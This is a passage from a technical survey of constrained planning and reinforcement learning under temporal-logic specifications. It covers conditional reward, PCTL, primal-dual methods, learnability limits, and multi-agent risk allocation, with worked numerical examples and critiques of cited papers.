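The expected reward in the constrained problem includes reward from runs that violate the specification. Suppose a policy satisfies the specification in 80% of runs, earning 4 in those runs and 34 in the rest. Its expected reward is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 34 = 10. A second policy has the same satisfaction probability and earns 9 in every run. Both policies meet a required probability of 0.80, so the first is the better solution to the constrained problem, even though its advantage comes entirely from violating runs.

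Conditional expected reward leaves those runs out:

E[R | φ] = E[R · 1_φ] / Pr(φ),

where 1_φ is 1 if the run satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise. The two policies now score 4 and 9, so the ranking reverses.

However, conditioning can reward deliberate failure, as with the robot that could raise its average by failing on low-earning days. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*, give an example that shows this clearly. Half of all runs go straight to the goal and earn r. In the other half, the agent can finish immediately and earn nothing, or gamble. A gamble has an even chance of adding 1 to the reward and letting the agent choose again. Otherwise the run fails. For r = 2, their formula gives:

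| Gambles before finishing | Probability of reaching the goal | Conditional expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 2.12 |
| never finishes | 0.50 | 2 |

The optimal policy is to gamble four times, which makes the agent fail in 47% of runs even though it could have succeeded in all of them. A required probability of success limits the gambling but doesn't remove the incentive. When the required probability is 0.75, the agent still gambles once and fails as often as it is allowed to.

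The example also shows why conditional reward is hard to compute. The agent has to count its gambles, because the optimal number is r + 2. That number depends on r even though the agent can no longer earn r once it has reached the gambling state. Ordinary value iteration can't account for this dependence, because it computes each state's value only from what can happen afterwards. Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether the best conditional reward exceeds a given value is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Their algorithm for finding an optimal policy takes exponential time.

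Strict priority removes the incentive to fail because it compares only policies with the highest possible satisfaction probability. Voloshin and colleagues use this approach when they leave violating runs out of their cost.

Another option is to give runs that violate φ a reward of zero, without dividing by Pr(φ). The two policies at the start of this discussion would then score 3.2 and 7.2. If rewards are never negative, violating φ cannot improve the result of any run. The agent may still need to remember its total reward so far, because it would lose that reward by violating φ.

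### Requirements at every state

An agent can meet the required probability and still reach situations where failure is likely, as on the delivery robot's middle route, which succeeds with probability 0.95 overall but only 0.79 on the one day in five that is wet. Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, lets the designer rule this out. In PCTL, P≥q(ψ) is true in a state if the runs that continue from there satisfy ψ with probability at least q. Designers can also nest these statements:

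P≥0.95( G P≥0.9( G ¬hazard ) ).

This formula requires that at least 95% of runs never reach a state from which the chance of entering the hazard zone is above 10%. If the weather is part of the state, the middle route fails, because on every wet day the robot is in such a state as soon as the weather is known. A route with a single crossing that carries a 5% risk in any weather passes. Its satisfaction probability is also 0.95, but its risk exceeds 10% only if the robot has slipped into the hazard zone.

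Setting the outer probability to one would make the formula much stricter than it looks. Once a robot is in the hazard zone, its probability of avoiding the zone is zero, so any possible entry would violate the formula and the inner limit of 0.9 would have no effect.

In *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025) look for a single policy that satisfies all the nested statements together. They extend the states of the decision process so that inequalities on individual transitions can enforce the whole formula. Their algorithm covers a restricted part of PCTL that includes the formula above. It finds a policy that satisfies the formula whenever some policy would still satisfy it with every probability threshold raised slightly.

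It is unknown whether any algorithm can solve the problem for all safety formulas in PCTL when policies may use memory and randomness. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the specification is instead a list of hazards, each with its own required probability from the start. Ohlmann and colleagues' algorithm also looks for a satisfying policy without maximising reward. Requirements at every state suit designers who object to concentrated risk, but they make the trade-off between reward and probability much harder to compute.

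### Optimising first and checking afterwards

A common shortcut is to maximise reward without the specification and then check whether the resulting policy is safe enough. *Verifiable Mission Planning for Space Operations* (Rommel, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to plan manoeuvres for GRACE-FO, a pair of satellites that measure Earth's gravity. The specification forbids any descent below 300 km and any new manoeuvre in the two monthly steps after the last one. The paper states the full constrained problem, with a required probability of 1 − δ, but its algorithm finds the reward-optimal policy first and uses the requirement only to test it.

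This procedure checks only the reward-optimal policy, at the left-hand end of the reward–probability curve. If that policy meets the required probability, it is also the constrained optimum, because no policy has a higher expected reward. If it fails, the procedure returns no policy, even when others meet the requirement. For the delivery robot with a required probability of 0.90, the procedure would find the fast route, which has a satisfaction probability of 0.80, and reject it. The constrained optimum mixes the fast and middle routes and has an expected reward of 8.67.

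The satellites' reward increases with altitude, so a policy that earns a high reward also tends to keep them well above 300 km. For a satellite starting at 490 km with 5 kg of fuel, the chosen policy gave a 95% chance of finishing above 425 km and almost no chance of finishing below 300 km. The model also records the time since the last manoeuvre, so it can enforce the spacing rule directly. The results are therefore little evidence about missions where reward and safety conflict.

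The published safety check also computes the wrong probability. Rommel and colleagues define the quantity to be checked as the satisfaction probability of the policy already chosen, but their recursive formula takes the maximum over all actions at each step, which gives the highest satisfaction probability that any policy could achieve. For the delivery robot, the formula would return 0.99, the value for the safe route, so the fast route would pass the check at a required probability of 0.90. To check the chosen policy, the recursion has to use that policy's action in each state.

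## Hidden states and unknown dynamics

The linear programme for V(p) assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that the designer knows every transition probability. The first assumption fails for a robot with noisy sensors, and the second fails when the designer has only data or a simulator.

### Planning without seeing the state

In a partially observable Markov decision process, the state is hidden, and the agent receives an observation at each step whose probability depends on that state. The agent must choose each action based on its history of observations and actions. The linear programme may assign different actions to two states that the agent cannot tell apart, and the agent cannot carry out such a policy. In the product model, the automaton state can be hidden too. For example, a robot that is unsure of its position may not know whether it has already entered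 the hazard zone.

In principle, the agent's belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states, can serve as the state of a new decision process. Kalagarla and colleagues point out that the set of beliefs to consider grows exponentially with the length of the run. Approximate solvers can cope with this when there is a single reward to maximise, so their method calls such a solver repeatedly:

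1. Choose a bound B and a starting weight λ between 0 and B.
2. Use the solver to find a policy that maximises expected reward plus λ times satisfaction probability.
3. Simulate the policy to estimate its satisfaction probability s.
4. Raise λ if s is below the required probability p, and lower it if s is above.
5. After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, return the mixed policy that draws each of the K policies with probability 1/K.

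This is a primal-dual method because it alternates between improving the policy (the primal variable) and the weight λ (the dual variable). With one specification and no other constraint, step 4 multiplies the ratio λ/(B − λ) by exp(η(p − s)), where η is a learning rate. This update keeps the weight between 0 and B. For example, with B = 50 and η = 2, if the policy satisfies the specification with probability 0.40 and the designer requires 0.70, the weight rises from 25 to 32.3.

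The delivery robot with three routes shows why the method returns a mixture rather than the last policy. At a required probability of 0.90, the weight moves up and down around 13.3, where the fast and middle routes tie. Each round on the fast route falls short of the requirement by 0.10, and each round on the middle route exceeds it by 0.05, so the weight falls half as fast as it rises. It therefore stays near 13.3 only if the middle route is chosen twice as often. Picking uniformly among the policies from all rounds then gives the fast route one third of the time and the middle route two thirds, which is the optimal mixture.

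### The guarantee and the bound on the weight

Let R_max be the highest expected reward without the specification. If the solver and the estimates are exact and the learning rate is √(ln 3/(2KB²)), Kalagarla and colleagues prove that the mixed policy satisfies

E[R] ≥ V(p) − e and Pr(φ) ≥ p − (R_max − V(p) + e)/B, where e = 2B√(2 ln 3/K).

The policy may thus miss the required probability slightly. Errors in the solver and the estimates add to e.

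The bound B on the weight has to exceed the expected reward lost per unit increase in the required probability, which is 13.3 for the delivery robot. With B = 10, the weight could never reach 13.3, so every round would select the fast route and the satisfaction probability would stay at 0.80. Above 13.3, a larger B tightens the guarantee on satisfaction. At p = 0.90, R_max − V(p) is 1.33, which contributes 0.027 to the possible shortfall in satisfaction probability when B = 50 and 0.003 when B = 500.

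A larger B also makes e larger, and keeping e constant takes a number of rounds proportional to B². With B = 50 and 100 rounds, e is 14.8, which is more than the delivery robot's entire reward. Reducing e to 0.1 would take about 2.2 million rounds, each of which requires solving a partially observed planning problem. A larger B also requires more accurate simulations, because the allowed error in the estimate of s is proportional to 1/B. For a realistic number of rounds, the theorem is therefore mainly a reason to expect convergence, and experiments have to provide the evidence that the method works.

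### A nearly constant price

Kalagarla and colleagues varied the required probability in what they call a reactive task. A robot on a grid must eventually reach a or b, and if it reaches b, it must then visit c without passing through d first:

F(a ∨ b) ∧ G(b → (¬d U c)).

The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.95 and otherwise slips. Its position reading is equally likely to show its true cell or any neighbouring one. One cell pays 1 and another pays 2 for each step spent there, with a discount factor of 0.99. With B = 50 and 100 rounds, the results were:

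| Required probability | Satisfaction probability | Expected reward | Reward lost per percentage point since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.31 | |
| 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.12 | 0.0095 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.0095 |

The expected reward lost per unit increase in the required probability is the same in both intervals, although rounding could change each figure by about a tenth. The three points appear to lie on one straight edge of the reward–probability curve, along which only the proportions of a mixture change.

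The robot's behaviour fits this explanation. In most runs it goes to a and stays there, which satisfies the specification. Occasionally it goes to b and stays there for the larger reward, never visiting c. If the first behaviour always satisfies the specification and the second never does, extending the line gives a reward of about 0.85 for the first and 1.8 for the second. The difference of 0.95 is the expected reward lost per unit increase in the probability of satisfying the specification. Both rewards are extrapolations, but they are plausible for a robot that needs some time to reach cells with rewards of 1 and 2 per step.

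Under this interpretation, the robot meets a required probability of 0.70 by deliberately violating the specification in about 29% of runs. Slips and bad position readings cause few of the failures. A designer who chose 0.70 to allow for unavoidable accidents would probably not want this policy, and could not detect the problem from the satisfaction probability alone.

The sweep also covered B = 5 and B = 500. At a required probability of 0.70, going from the smaller value to the larger raised the satisfaction probability from 0.69 to 0.72 and lowered the reward from 1.14 to 1.11. The other two requirements showed the same pattern. The update rule explains most of this effect. The weight starts at a fixed fraction of B and has to fall to about 0.95, the rate at which reward trades off against satisfaction probability. Until then, the solver keeps returning cautious policies, which stay in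 the final mixture. Making B ten times as large should add ln 10/(ηK) to the average satisfaction probability, or about 0.012 with the learning rate of 2 used here. The observed increases were 0.01 to 0.02.

That learning rate is over a thousand times the value in the theorem, which is 0.0015 for B = 50 and 100 rounds. The formal guarantee therefore does not apply to these runs, although the method came within 0.02 of the required probability in all nine.

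### Looking before acting

When information is hidden, it can be worth spending time to find out what the specification requires. In another experiment, a robot has to visit *a* and avoid an object that is in either the bottom-left or the top-right corner. The reward per step is 2 in the bottom-left corner and 4 in the top-right. The robot's sensor detects an adjacent object with probability 0.9 in the bottom-left corner but only 0.1 in the top-right, and it never gives a false alarm.

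Suppose the object is equally likely to be in either corner at first. If the robot passes next to the bottom-left corner and detects nothing, the probability that the object is there falls from 50% to 9%. If it detects nothing next to the top-right corner, the probability that the object is there falls only to 47%. The learned policy usually goes to a by way of the bottom-left corner, where the robot gets its information about the more valuable top-right corner. It then settles in the top-right corner unless the object seems to be there.

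The final policy reached a satisfaction probability of 0.81 in this task, against a requirement of 0.85. A plot of the rounds shows that the policy met the requirement in most of them, so the weight kept falling until the solver returned a policy that ignored the specification, and the reward jumped. The weight then rose and the cycle restarted. Because the final policy draws uniformly from all the rounds, it sometimes draws one of the policies that ignore the specification. Kalagarla and colleagues report rare runs in which the robot disregards the object completely.

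A similar shortfall occurred in a task where a hidden coin flip decides the order in which the robot must visit a and b. The robot can learn the order by visiting a particular cell, but each step before the final goal reduces the reward by 1. The policy took the detour to this cell and satisfied the specification with probability 0.87, below the required 0.90.

| Task | Required | Reached | Expected reward | B |
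|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a, avoid two unsafe cells | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 8 |
| Reactive task | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.01 | 10 |
| Object in an unknown corner | 0.85 | 0.81 | 2.73 | 20 |
| Unknown visiting order | 0.90 | 0.87 | −14 | 100 |

The failure rates were 19% instead of the permitted 15%, and 13% instead of 10%. Kalagarla and colleagues describe these violations as small, but they look larger when expressed as failure rates, and they matter for a hard specification.

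Some of the shortfall should be easy to remove. The method already records each round's reward and satisfaction probability, and a small linear programme can use these records to choose better proportions than 1/K for each policy. Kalagarla and colleagues propose this to reduce the mixture to at most three policies. The same programme could enforce the full required probability if some recorded policies exceed it, to the extent that the estimates are correct.

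### Why some specifications cannot be learned

The primal-dual method needs a model to plan with. In reinforcement learning, the agent knows the states and actions but must learn the transition probabilities by trying actions. The usual standard for such an algorithm is "probably approximately correct" learning. For any ε and α, the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − α, using a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, 1/α and the numbers of states and actions.

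Yang and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this standard for an LTL formula in every environment only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether it holds. For example, "avoid the hazard for 100 steps" is finitary, but "always avoid the hazard" and "eventually inspect" are not.

Their counterexample amounts to a closed door with two buttons. Each press of one button opens the door with probability u, and each press of the other jams it forever with probability u. Otherwise nothing happens. The specification is F open. A robot that keeps pressing the correct button satisfies it with probability one, while a robot that keeps pressing the wrong one never does. Until the robot has seen the door open or jam, it has no way to tell the buttons apart and can only guess. To pick the right button with probability at least 1 − α, it needs at least

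ln(2α)/ln(1 − u)

samples. With α = 0.05, this is 230 samples for u = 0.01, about 23,000 for u = 0.0001 and 2.3 million for u = 0.000001. The robot doesn't know u, so no number of samples is enough for every possible door. A simulator that lets it test any action in any state does not help.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If only the first 20 presses count and u is 0.0001, even the correct button opens the door with probability of only about 0.002, so a wrong guess barely lowers the chance of success. In general, a transition too rare to appear in the samples has little effect within a fixed number of steps. Specifications on runs of a known maximum length are therefore learnable in this sense.

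The theorem concerns policies that maximise the satisfaction probability, but the door example also poses a problem when a probability is required. Until the door moves, the agent cannot use its data to distinguish a policy that satisfies the specification with probability one from a policy that never satisfies it. Long-run average reward has the same problem. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that safety specifications are not learnable to this standard, and notes that an average reward can encode a safety specification by giving a reward of 1 for every safe step. On endless runs, both the reward and the specification can therefore depend on transitions that the agent has never seen.

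Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on the two-button problem. As they lowered u from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

A learner can obtain a guarantee if it knows something about the transitions in advance. It may know a lower limit on every non-zero transition probability, which the robot can use to work out how long to press a button before concluding that nothing will happen. Alternatively, it may know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities.

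Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, instead assume that the learner knows how quickly runs show their long-term behaviour, as measured by the ε-recurrence time T. Under a fixed policy, T is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has settled in an end component and visited each of that component's states twice. For a decision process, T is the largest such time over all deterministic stationary policies. In the door example, T grows as u shrinks.

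The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from counts. It treats any action tried fewer than k times in a state as if it led to certain success, so the best policy in the estimated model favours under-tested actions. The learner follows this policy for T steps, updates the counts and plans again. It stops when the policy can no longer reach an under-tested action within T steps. With high confidence, the final policy's satisfaction probability is within 6ε of the maximum.

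The number of samples is polynomial in T, but T can be very large. Perez and colleagues give an upper bound on T for a learner that knows only the smallest non-zero transition probability. For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 740 billion steps. This covers the worst case, in which a run has to complete one particular unlikely path through all ten states. Most processes settle far sooner, but a designer who relies on the minimum probability alone may get a correct guarantee that has no practical use.

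The alternative is to weaken the guarantee or the specification. Yang and colleagues mention algorithms that stop after a fixed time and report a bound on how far from optimal the policy might be, even if that bound is no narrower than the full range from 0 to 1. Other methods replace LTL with a discounted or otherwise relaxed logic, or guarantee only that the policy becomes optimal in the limit.

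### What recent learning methods enforce

Four recent methods learn under temporal-logic requirements but enforce different kinds of requirement. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) uses a probability threshold, while *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) limits an expected cost. The other two methods use priorities. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) puts safety first, and Kazemi and colleagues put the whole specification first.

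| Method | Requirement | What it maximises | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and colleagues | probability threshold, met to within ε | probability of a second recurrence condition | finite number of samples, given some knowledge of the process |
| Zhang and colleagues | limit on expected discounted cost | discounted reward | convergence to the neighbourhood of a stationary point |
| Manganaris and colleagues | priority for safety | discounted reward for completing the task | convergence in the limit for finite models |
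| Kazemi and colleagues | priority for the specification | long-run average reward | convergence in the limit, with reward within ε of the best |

None of the four maximises a general reward subject to a required probability.

Wagner and colleagues maximise the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, subject to a minimum probability of visiting another set infinitely often. For example, a robot might maximise its chance of servicing some locations forever while keeping at least a required chance of always returning to its charger. The learner can sample any action in any state. It first finds the end components, which requires knowing only which transitions are possible, and merges each one into a single state. An existing algorithm can then solve the resulting constrained average-reward problem.

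Apart from constants and logarithms, the method needs 1/u + τ/ε² samples for each state and action, where u is a lower limit on certain non-zero transition probabilities and τ is an upper limit on the expected time a run takes to settle. No algorithm can do much better. For u = 0.001, τ = 100 and ε = 0.05, the terms are 1,000 and 40,000, so most of the samples are used to estimate probabilities accurately. With the same τ and ε, the term for rare transitions, 1/u, is the larger one only when u is below 0.000025. It disappears in the simpler problem of reaching target states from which a run never leaves.

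Wagner and colleagues also show that a single stationary policy, the usual output of deep reinforcement learning, may not be enough. As in the example from Etessami and colleagues, an agent that leaves a state with a fixed positive probability on each visit eventually leaves with probability one, so it may have to choose whether to leave once, before the run.

Zhang and colleagues extend proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method for training neural-network policies. During training, automata monitor several LTL rules and assign a cost whenever the agent breaks one, with larger costs for more serious rules. The method adjusts a penalty weight to keep the expected discounted cost within a limit. Like other limits on discounted cost, this one does not determine the probability of satisfying the rules.

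In the driving simulator CARLA, the collision rate was 0.143 with a cost limit of 0.02 and 0.170 with a limit of 0.1, compared with 0.262 for ordinary PPO. With the looser limit, the car completed 23.6% of its route, against 1.3% for ordinary PPO. These are averages over three training runs, and the variation was large. The collision rate of 0.143, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.110.

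Tightening the limit also did not reliably reduce collisions. Collision rates were 0.229, 0.273 and 0.395 with limits of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.5. With the 0.02 limit, the reported average cost was 0.25, which seems to clearly violate the limit if both figures use the same scale. A version that penalised only collisions, without temporal rules, completed 26.9% of the route with a collision rate of 0.193. Its route completion varied even more between training runs, but its results make it hard to attribute the improvement to temporal logic.

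The second test, a robot moving among coloured zones, shows no clear benefit from adding LTL costs. Ordinary PPO earned a reward of 17.95 and hit walls at a rate of 3.7%. The two versions with LTL costs earned 17.86 and 18.61, with wall-hit rates of 4.3% and 4.7%. Wall hits don't measure whether a run satisfied the temporal rules, and the published comparison doesn't give the share of runs that did.

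Manganaris and colleagues use the automaton to find, at each stage of a task, what the robot must avoid and which goals it should reach next. For every action, their method learns the expected future reward and the expected minimum of a safety margin over the rest of the run. The margin is negative whenever the robot violates a safety condition. The robot picks the action with the highest expected reward among those whose expected minimum margin is above zero.

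This rule guarantees safety only if the outcome is certain. If an action leads to a minimum margin of 0.5 in 90% of runs and −0.5 in the rest, its expected minimum is 0.4, so the robot may take it despite a 10% chance of a violation. The rule also gives the designer no way to choose a required probability of satisfying the specification.

On a task with one goal and one forbidden region, success rates were 100% for a simulated point robot, 95% for a quadcopter and 85% for a four-legged robot. The better of two earlier methods reached at most 15% on any task with a safety condition. On a task with three goals and two obstacles, a policy for a robot arm succeeded in all 16 simulated runs and then worked on a real arm.

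An average success rate can hide training runs that fail completely. When the point robot had to avoid a region only until it reached its first goal, the success rate averaged 60% over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points. Three runs at 100% and two at zero would give exactly these figures. A designer who trained one policy would then get either a reliable one or a useless one, rather than one that works 60% of the time.

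Replacing the minimum margin with a discounted sum of costs reduced success on the safety tasks from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of four cost limits. Manganaris and colleagues argue that learning whether a run will ever become unsafe is easier than predicting its total future cost. Their argument is compatible with the experience of Mestres and colleagues, whose learning tended to stall with one pass-or-fail signal per run, because the margin gives the learner information at every step, including how close it came to a violation.

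Kazemi and colleagues give the specification priority over reward and learn from one endless run, without returning the robot to a starting position after mistakes. This works only if the agent can always get from any state to any other, and adding the automaton that tracks the specification may remove that property. For example, a specification might require the robot to eventually stay in the bay forever or eventually stay out of it forever. The automaton must commit to one option and cannot switch afterward, so a learner that commits too early never explores the other.

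They add an action that returns the automaton to its initial state, at a penalty, while the robot stays where it is. The method covers only absolute liveness specifications. A run that satisfies such a specification still satisfies it after any finite beginning is added, so any finite number of resets is allowed. This excludes safety formulas such as G ¬hazard, but a robot that learns from a single run could not recover from violating such a formula anyway.

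In seven tests that combined a specification with a reward, the learned policies satisfied the specification with probability one. Average reward was within 0.005 of the optimum in six tests and 0.1 below it in the seventh. Training took less than two seconds each time, but the largest product model had only 896 states.

The method needs a large enough penalty for resets and a small enough probability of switching from earning reward to seeking an accepting transition. Suitable values always exist, but they depend on the unknown process, and Kazemi and colleagues tuned theirs by hand. Shao (2025) similarly objects in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that it is unclear how to choose the settings on which the optimality proofs of earlier LTL methods depend.

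## Dividing one required probability among several agents

When several agents share a mission, the mission may fail as soon as one of them violates its specification. If agent i has specification φᵢ, the team specification is the conjunction φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, and the designer sets one required probability, 1 − δ, for the conjunction. The team can plan as if it were a single large agent, or the designer can divide the allowed failure probability δ among the agents and let each plan with its own share.

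### One model for the whole team

A joint state lists every agent's state, and a joint action lists one action per agent. If the agents move independently, the probability of a joint transition is the product of the individual probabilities. Adding an automaton for the team specification gives a product model, and the linear programme for one agent applies to this model unchanged.

The difficulty is that the programme grows rapidly with the number of agents. In one experiment by Kalagarla and colleagues, two robots move on a 4 × 4 grid, and each has to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle. With 16 positions and five actions per robot, five automaton states and 16 time steps, the programme has 512,000 unknowns. A third robot of the same kind would raise this to about 74 million.

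Under the resulting policy, each robot's action also depends on the positions of all the others, so the robots have to keep exchanging that information. In their work on partially observable and multi-agent processes, Kalagarla and colleagues study teams whose agents lack this information. Every agent sees a shared state and everyone's actions, but each local state is visible only to the agent it belongs to. The team specification combines a shared formula with one local formula per agent, each with its own automaton. An agent can forget its earlier local states without loss, because its current local state, the state of its own automaton and the shared history are enough for an optimal policy. Their method of repeatedly adjusting a weight on satisfaction still works, but each round requires solving a team planning problem, which is intractable in general.

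A joint requirement can also produce unwelcome behaviour. In the two-robot experiment, four of the five automaton states record which goals the robots have reached, and the fifth means "violated". Once one robot hits its obstacle, the team has failed, so the other robot no longer has a reason to avoid its own obstacle.

### Splitting the allowance

The team fails if at least one agent fails. The probability of this is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, a fact known as Boole's inequality. For two agents with allowances δ₁ and δ₂,

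Pr(¬φ₁ ∨ ¬φ₂) ≤ Pr(¬φ₁) + Pr(¬φ₂) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂.

If δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ δ, the team meets its required probability whenever each agent meets its own. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits Prékopa (1999) with this method of replacing one joint requirement with several separate ones.

The inequality holds however the agents' failures are related. If two agents each succeed with probability 0.9, both succeed with probability at least 0.80. The exact probability is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if their failures are independent, 0.80 if they never fail in the same run, and 0.90 if they always fail together.

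For ten agents with a team requirement of 0.90, an equal split gives each agent a failure allowance of 0.01 and a required probability of 0.99. If failures were independent, 0.9895 would be enough, so the inequality makes each agent's requirement only slightly stricter than necessary. The difference is larger when the team requirement is low. For a team requirement of 0.50, the equal split requires 0.95 from each agent, while 0.933 would be enough if failures were independent.

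A larger loss can come from giving up coordination. Suppose each of two robots can follow its specification and earn 6, or ignore it and earn 10, and the team must satisfy both specifications with probability at least 0.90. If each robot has a failure allowance of 0.05, it ignores its specification in 5% of runs, and the two earn an average of 12.4 in total. If they instead use a shared random draw to ignore their specifications in the same 10% of runs, they earn 12.8. This doubles the extra reward over full compliance from 0.4 to 0.8. With ten robots, a shared draw would give ten times as much extra reward as separate allowances. The robots don't need to communicate during the run to share a draw, since, as Kalagarla and colleagues note, agents can use random-number generators with a common seed.

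Under the shared draw, each robot satisfies its own specification with probability 0.90 instead of 0.95. If each violation does separate damage, the split is the better requirement, because it ensures a minimum probability for each specification as well as for their conjunction.

### Why an even split can waste reward

Suppose two robots earn separate rewards, which are summed, and the team's required probability is 0.94. That leaves six percentage points of failure probability to divide between them. Robot A is the delivery robot with three routes, for which V(0.97) = 7. Between 0.95 and 0.99, its reward falls by 0.5 units for each percentage point added to its required probability. Robot B has V(0.97) = 6.6, and its reward falls by only 0.2 units per point over the same range. Neither robot can achieve a probability above 0.99.

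| Allowance of A | Allowance of B | Reward of A | Reward of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3 points | 7.0 | 6.6 | 13.6 |
| 4 points | 2 points | 7.5 | 6.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 points | 1 point | 8.0 | 6.2 | 14.2 |

Moving two points of allowance from B to A raises the total reward by 0.6 and leaves the team's guarantee unchanged. Agent A would gain little from a sixth point, because below 0.95 its curve falls by only 0.13 per point.

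The general problem is to maximise Σ Vᵢ(1 − δᵢ) subject to Σ δᵢ ≤ δ. Let an agent's slope be the rate at which its reward falls as its required probability rises. If one agent's slope is steeper than another's, moving allowance to the agent with the steeper slope increases the total reward. All agents therefore have the same slope at the best split, which is the equal-slope rule. At a corner of a curve, the slope jumps, and the common value only has to lie within the jump. In the example, any common value from 0.2 to 0.5 per point supports the best split.

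Ono and Williams (2009), in *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, turned this rule into a market. A coordinator announces a price for risk, and each agent replies with the allowance it would buy. The coordinator raises the price if the agents ask for more than the team has, and lowers it if they ask for less. For robots A and B:

| Price per point | A asks for | B asks for | Result |
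|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5 points | at least 5 points | too much demand, so the price rises |
| 0.60 | 1 point | 1 point | too little demand, so the price falls |
| 0.30 | 5 points | 1 point | demand equals the six points available |

The agents don't have to reveal their models or their curves. In an example from Ono and Williams, a water tanker and a reconnaissance aircraft fight a forest fire, and losing either one ends the mission. Flying low helps both aircraft, but it helps the tanker more, so the tanker should receive most of the allowed probability of failure.

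Ono and Williams (2009), in *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*, compared running times on randomly generated problems. With eight agents, a centralised planner took 318.5 seconds on average and the market-based method took 37.5 seconds. With two agents, the times were 13.9 and 6.4 seconds. The market-based method adjusted the price using Brent's method, a standard algorithm for finding where a function crosses zero. When the coordinator instead changed the price in proportion to the excess demand, as in the classical economic model, eight agents took 797.8 seconds.

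Brent's method requires total demand to change continuously with the price. Demand typically does so for the vehicles Ono and Williams consider, which move in continuous space under random disturbances. It does not for a finite decision process, because the reward–probability curve has straight edges. Suppose A and B have seven points to share. Together they ask for six at any price slightly above 0.2 and for at least ten at any price slightly below it. At exactly 0.2, A takes five and B earns the same net amount with any allowance from one point to five, so the coordinator has to assign B the remaining two.

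The rule also requires mixed policies. Without them, the curves are step functions, and there may be no common rate of exchange between reward and probability that leads to the best split. The reward must also be a sum of terms that each depend on only one agent, because A has no curve of its own if its reward depends on where B is.

### Planning for the worst partner that keeps its promise

The assume-guarantee method of Kalagarla and colleagues handles rewards that depend on both agents. The designer fixes the allowances δ₁ and δ₂ in advance. Agent 1 guarantees that it will satisfy φ₁ with probability at least 1 − δ₁, and assumes that agent 2 will satisfy φ₂ with probability at least 1 − δ₂. It then solves

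max over π₁ of min over π₂ of E[R(π₁, π₂)],

where both policies must meet their own requirements. Agent 2 solves the mirror image of this problem. Each agent's guarantee makes the other's assumption true.

Planning for the worst possible partner is usually too cautious, but the assumption about φ₂ limits this caution. In the grid experiments, the team earns more when the robots are in different cells, so a malicious partner could lower the team's reward by heading for wherever agent 1 is likely to be. It can't do this for long if it must almost always reach the opposite corner of the grid.

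Written out directly, the problem is not linear. The robots move independently and each acts only on its own state, so the expected reward is a sum of terms r · x · y, where x and y are the two robots' probabilities of taking particular actions in particular states. Linear-programming duality removes the products in three steps:

1. Hold x fixed. Minimising over y is then an ordinary linear programme.
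2. Replace it by its dual, a maximisation problem with the same optimal value. In the dual, x appears only in the constraints, and only linearly.
3. Maximise over x and the dual variables together. Because both levels are now maximisations, they form one linear programme.

On the 4 × 4 grid, each robot's programme has 4,609 unknowns, compared with 512,000 for the joint model. The programme's optimal value is a lower bound on the reward the team will earn, because the agent planned for a set of partner policies that includes the actual one. One of the dual variables measures how fast this bound rises with the partner's required probability. A stricter requirement on agent 2 can therefore raise the reward that agent 1 can guarantee, even though it restricts what the team may do.

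Kalagarla and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In one, each robot had to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle, with required probabilities of 0.9 for each robot and 0.8 for the team. In the other, each robot had to visit two places in order and avoid a third, with required probabilities of 0.95 for each robot and 0.9 for the team. The team earned a reward of 2 per step when the robots were in different cells and 1 when they shared one. The table gives the smallest and largest grid for each task.

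| Task and grid | Centralised reward | Assume-guarantee reward | Share of centralised reward | Centralised time | Assume-guarantee time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, 4 × 4 | 30.95 | 30.29 | 97.9% | 111 s | 2.2 s | 51 times |
| One goal, 8 × 8 | 38.95 | 38.40 | 98.6% | 34,181 s | 57 s | 595 times |
| Two goals, 4 × 4 | 32.00 | 31.56 | 98.6% | 427 s | 3.6 s | 119 times |
| Two goals, 6 × 6 | 36.00 | 35.94 | 99.8% | 12,394 s | 18 s | 686 times |

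The speed-ups are large and grow with the grid. The rewards are harder to interpret, partly because two robots that never separated would still earn 16 on the smallest grid. Earning 97.9% of the total reward there therefore means earning about 96% of what the team could gain by separating. The remaining gap combines the losses from splitting the allowance, acting without seeing the other robot, and planning for a hostile partner.

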